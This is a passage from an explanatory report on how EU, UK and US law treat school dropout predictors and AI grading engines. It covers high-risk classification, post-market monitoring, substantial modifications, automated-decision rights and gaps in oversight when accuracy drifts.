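Texas districts often appeal on a student's behalf because a higher score helps the district too. A school has less reason to dispute its own risk list, and a counsellor with a full caseload may welcome a shorter one. In Nevada, by contrast, districts had an incentive to keep the list long, because each label brought them extra money.

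The students with the strongest complaint may be those who needed help but were not flagged by the dropout predictor. They have no flag to appeal, and probably don't know that a list of flagged students exists. A school can give them a way to get help only if it lets students, parents and teachers request support for unflagged students and keeps some support places open for them.

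## Legal duties and how they treat changing systems

Most of the checks described so far are voluntary, so a school that never tests its dropout predictor usually breaks no law. The European Union's AI Act will make some checks compulsory for systems it classes as *high-risk*. The label depends on what a system is for, so even an excellent grading engine can be high-risk.

### Which school systems are high-risk

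The Act lists four uses in education:

- deciding who gets into a school, college or course, or assigning people to one
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
- assessing what level of education a person will receive or can access
- monitoring students for cheating during tests

High-risk systems are legal, but the companies that provide them and the schools that use them have extra duties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the list of high-risk uses. A grading engine is high-risk if its scores count towards a final result, even if each score is only for a quiz, but not if it only gives feedback on practice work. A change in use can make the same software high-risk. For example, a learning assistant becomes high-risk if teachers use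 its reports to help decide end-of-term grades.

Adding a human marker does not remove the label, because the engine's purpose stays the same. A provider can exempt a listed system that has only a minor role, such as a calculator that averages marks or a tool that checks a teacher's exam questions for ambiguous wording. But the provider cannot exempt a listed system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate or predict something about them.

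The Commission published the draft in May 2026. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version had appeared by early December. Even the final version will not bind the courts.

### Is a dropout predictor covered?

The list does not mention dropout prediction, and providers cannot add to it by analogy. A dropout predictor is therefore high-risk only if it fits one of the four listed uses. It clearly profiles students, but profiling only stops a listed system from using the exemption.

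The main argument against covering a dropout predictor is that it forecasts an event, whereas evaluating learning outcomes means judging what a student knows or can do. The draft also leaves out learning analytics platforms that track students' engagement and progress to inform teachers, and a list of students for a counsellor to phone looks much like the output of such a platform. Extra duties might also lead a small school to give up its predictor, although a simple rule about absences and failed courses would probably fall outside the Act and might work about as well.

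The argument for covering dropout prediction starts with how schools use the scores. The draft treats a system as high-risk if it assigns students to courses within a school or classifies students with special needs by how much support they require. Racine's middle schools used Wisconsin's dropout scores in a similar way when choosing students for a special programme. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page also warns that badly designed systems can perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination, which was the main complaint about Wisconsin's predictor.

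On the current draft, the answer probably depends on the use:

| Use of the risk score | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A counsellor phones the students on the list | Probably not | It resembles learning analytics |
| A school moves flagged students into a remedial course | Probably | It assigns students to a course |
| A college rejects applicants with a high predicted risk | Yes | It decides admission |
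| A school offers its few tutoring places to flagged students | Unclear | It affects support, but the draft's examples concern special needs and course levels |
| A state funds districts by the number of flagged students, as Nevada does | Probably not | It does not decide any one student's education |

The tutoring case matters most because schools often respond to a flag with tutoring, and a student the system fails to flag may miss out on a place she needed. The final guidelines should settle this case.

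A school can also change a system's legal status by using it for a new purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a company that builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose chatbot. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the chatbot's purpose. By the same reasoning, a school could become the provider of a predictor sold for planning phone calls if it used the scores to place students in courses. The school would then have a provider's duties without access to the model.

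Some uses are harder to classify. In another of CERRE's examples, university staff have a chatbot write sample solutions and then grade students' answers against them by hand. The chatbot gives no grades, but its mistakes could affect every student's mark.

### Dates and systems already in use

The duties for high-risk systems in education were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month.

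If a provider lawfully sold a system before 2 December 2027, the Act's new duties apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. This exemption covers the type and model, not just the copies already sold. A company that sells one copy of a grading engine in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same engine in 2029 without meeting the new requirements.

This rewards companies for leaving old systems alone. Suppose two companies sell similar predictors that become less accurate as students change. The company that redesigns its model takes on the full set of duties, while the one that does nothing avoids them.

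The incentive to leave a system unchanged is weaker for systems intended for public authorities, because their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. That should cover many state schools and exam authorities, but a private college may be able to keep an unchanged system indefinitely. There is a reasonable case for a transition period, since schools might otherwise have to drop working systems halfway through a year. A final deadline for everyone would have avoided that disruption without giving some providers a lasting reason not to improve their systems.

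### Duties while a system is in use

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override their results and stop them. Schools must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. The Act mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. But it does not require a person to read every essay, so it is less strict on this point than England's ban on AI as the sole marker.

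Providers must also collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life, which is called post-market monitoring. The provider of a dropout predictor will need schools' help, because schools hold the graduation records. The Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties begin.

Schools must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system themselves. If a school has reason to think the system puts health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must stop using it and tell the provider and the national authority. A provider that finds its system no longer meets the requirements must fix, withdraw, disable or recall it.

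These duties are much stronger than anything Wisconsin's schools had, but the Act sets no minimum kappa and no maximum share of missed students. The provider chooses suitable measures and must justify them. The provider of a dropout predictor could monitor inputs diligently for four years before it had any graduation results to compare with the predictions.

A separate rule covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect the data it later learns from. Providers must reduce this risk as far as possible in systems that "continue to learn" after sale. The rule clearly covers a predictor that updates itself during use, but it is less clear whether it covers one that its developers retrain only once a year. Yearly retraining can create the same problem. If tutoring keeps absent students from dropping out, the retrained model can learn that absence is harmless. Providers would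 therefore be wise to address feedback loops in both kinds of system.

Checking for bias often requires sensitive data, such as ethnicity or disability. Since the 2026 amendment, deployers as well as providers may use such data for this purpose when strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A school that wants to test its eighth-grade predictions against graduation results therefore needs a lawful retention period of more than four years. The amendment permits these checks but does not require them.

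Public bodies that use high-risk systems in education must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using them, and update the assessment if relevant facts change. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for these assessments until 15 January 2027. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and send the results to the national authority. A school that starts using its dropout predictor to assign courses instead of to plan phone calls would have an obvious reason to update its assessment.

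### When does a change require a new assessment?

Before a provider puts a high-risk system on the market, it must carry out a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. In education, the provider does this without an outside examiner. It must repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*, a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

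Changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider specified them, and their effect on performance, in the original documentation. A provider that plans for more changes needs fewer new assessments, and CERRE points out that this gives providers a strategic choice about how broad to make the first one.

A dropout predictor that its developers retrain every summer might not strictly "continue to learn", because its weights stay fixed during the school year. But if the first assessment covered the planned retraining, the new version should still fall outside the definition of a substantial modification. A good plan would name the data source, the date and the tests. It might allow a new version only if that version misses no larger a share of the dropouts in any group than the old one did, when both are tested on the latest students with known outcomes.

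Suppose one summer's model misses many more students with disabilities. CERRE raises a similar case in hiring, where routine retraining on new data slightly changes performance across demographic groups, and treats it as a grey area. Under a precise plan, the school's new model would fail the test, so the developers could not release it as a planned change. If the plan were only "we retrain every year", it would be unclear whether they could. Either way, the new model would have to meet the Act's requirements on accuracy and data.

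A grading company may build its engine on another company's language model, which the supplier may later replace. The five updates that Sunkavalli tested moved average essay scores by 19 to 133 points out of 1,000. If the plan allowed the average to change by at most 20 points, only one update would have met that limit, and it could still have changed some groups' scores by more.

The company would probably need a new assessment if it did not plan for the replacement and the new model affects accuracy. A plan that permitted any future model would be a weak defence, because nobody can specify in advance how an unknown model will perform. The Act also requires the company and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply. The European Union's 2026 amendment explicitly added this duty to those whose breach can lead to fines.

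A school could also be responsible for a change. If it replaces the model and this is a substantial modification, the school becomes the provider. A smaller adjustment, such as lowering the threshold for flagging students from 40% to 20%, is harder to classify because the code and training data stay the same but the school may flag twice as many students. The vendor probably foresaw the change if it built the setting and tested that range.

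The test also works less well when systems are linked. CERRE describes a hospital where a planned update to one system's risk scores makes other systems less reliable, although nobody has changed them. The same could happen in a school whose dropout predictor uses scores from a grading engine. An update that made the engine grade more strictly could raise students' predicted risk of dropping out. The grading company might have followed its plan, and the predictor's provider might not know about the update.

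### Automated decisions and explanations

European data-protection law already applies to both kinds of system, whether or not they are high-risk. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. It makes exceptions for explicit consent, for contracts that require such a decision and for decisions that a law authorises with safeguards. The rule could well cover a final exam grade that an engine alone decides, but probably not a phone call from a counsellor.

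Having a person approve the result does not always avoid the rule on automated decisions. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on the score. A school that gave out tutoring places strictly in order of risk score could face a similar argument, even if a counsellor signed the list.

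Students can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind such a decision. In 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that the organisation must explain in plain terms how it used the person's data, and that a complex formula is not enough. One way to do this is to show how different data would have changed the result. For example, a school could tell a student that five fewer absences would have taken her below the threshold. A company that claims trade secrecy may have to show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides what the person may see.

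The AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a person makes the final decision. Someone can request an explanation if a deployer's decision relied on a listed high-risk system and significantly affected her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. If a dropout predictor is not on the high-risk list, a student whose counsellor made the final decision may have neither this right nor the protection of Article 22 of the GDPR.

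The United Kingdom loosened its version of Article 22 in February 2026, when changes made by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. Organisations can now make significant automated decisions on most legal grounds, but they must tell the person about the decision, let her comment on and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as ethnicity or health, so a predictor like Wisconsin's, which used race, would be more restricted than one that used only attendance and grades.

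Data-protection law deals with drift only indirectly. An organisation that has assessed the risks of its data processing must review that assessment when the risks change, and it must keep personal data accurate. But a school could correct every attendance record and still use a model that had learned an outdated link between attendance and dropping out.

### The United States

No federal law in the United States sets general duties for AI in schools. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) gives parents the right to inspect their child's education records and ask the school to correct anything inaccurate or misleading. These rights pass to the student when she turns 18 or starts college. A risk score stored under a student's name is probably an education record. A parent could have wrongly logged absences corrected, but FERPA does not let her contest the judgement behind a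 properly recorded grade. It also does not require a school to test a dropout predictor or tell families that it uses one.

Civil-rights laws prohibit schools that receive federal money from discriminating by race, sex or disability, including in decisions made with AI. It is harder to challenge a system that applies the same rule to everyone but harms one racial group more. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals cannot sue over such effects under the federal rules on race, which leaves enforcement to government agencies. An executive order in April 2025 told agencies to give these cases low priority, and that December the Justice Department removed this kind of claim from its own rules on race discrimination.

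State tests get more federal scrutiny than dropout predictors. Under the Every Student Succeeds Act, the main federal law on schools, the tests that states use to hold schools accountable must be valid and reliable. The US Department of Education has outside experts review the evidence, including how the tests are scored and how the state maintains their quality over time. A state that makes a significant change to its tests may have to submit new evidence. These requirements give states a reason to monitor their grading engines, but an occasional document review is unlikely to catch a fault that affects one essay in 500.

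In its July 2025 guidance on AI, the department told schools that they may spend federal grants on AI if they follow existing law. It encouraged them to involve parents and keep educators in charge, but the guidance created no new duty to monitor a system after purchase.

Colorado went further with its 2024 AI law, which covered systems that play a substantial part in important decisions, including those about educational opportunities. Deployers would have had to review these systems for discrimination every year and reassess their effects within 90 days of a substantial modification. Like the EU Act, the law did not count changes from learning as substantial modifications if the developer had planned and documented them in advance.

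Those duties never took effect. Colorado postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law focuses on telling people when an automated system influences an important decision. After an unfavourable decision, they can get an explanation, correct wrong data and ask for human review. These rights could help a rejected college applicant but are less useful to a student whom a dropout predictor failed to flag, because she may never learn that anyone made a decision about her.

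California's privacy rules on automated decisions also cover education, including admissions. They apply to businesses, which must comply from January 2027, but not to public schools. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, prohibits using AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, but unequal results alone do not prove intent. All these state laws face some uncertainty because a December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

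### Who must notice, and what must they do?

The laws differ most in what happens when a system becomes less accurate and no student has complained.

| Law | Who must notice | What they must then do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 | The provider, through monitoring, and the school, while using the system | The provider must restore compliance or withdraw the system. The school must stop using it if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights |
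| EU and UK data-protection law | The school or exam body, if the risks of its data processing change | Review its risk assessment, correct wrong data and respond to challenges |
| US federal rules on state tests | The state | Maintain the quality of its tests and give federal reviewers evidence |
| FERPA and US civil-rights law | Nobody has a specific duty to look for falling accuracy | Respond to a request, complaint or investigation |
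| Colorado's new law, from January 2027 | Mainly the person who receives an unfavourable decision | The deployer must explain it, correct wrong data and offer human review |

Only the EU AI Act requires both the company and the school to monitor a system in use, and it may not cover the typical dropout predictor. A grading engine for final exams in the EU will therefore have much closer legal supervision than a list used to choose which students a counsellor calls. Lighter supervision of the list makes sense if the only danger is an unnecessary call to a wrongly flagged student, but less sense if the list is also used to decide who gets help. A predictor that has become less accurate could then leave more struggling students without help, and nobody would have a clear legal duty to find out.
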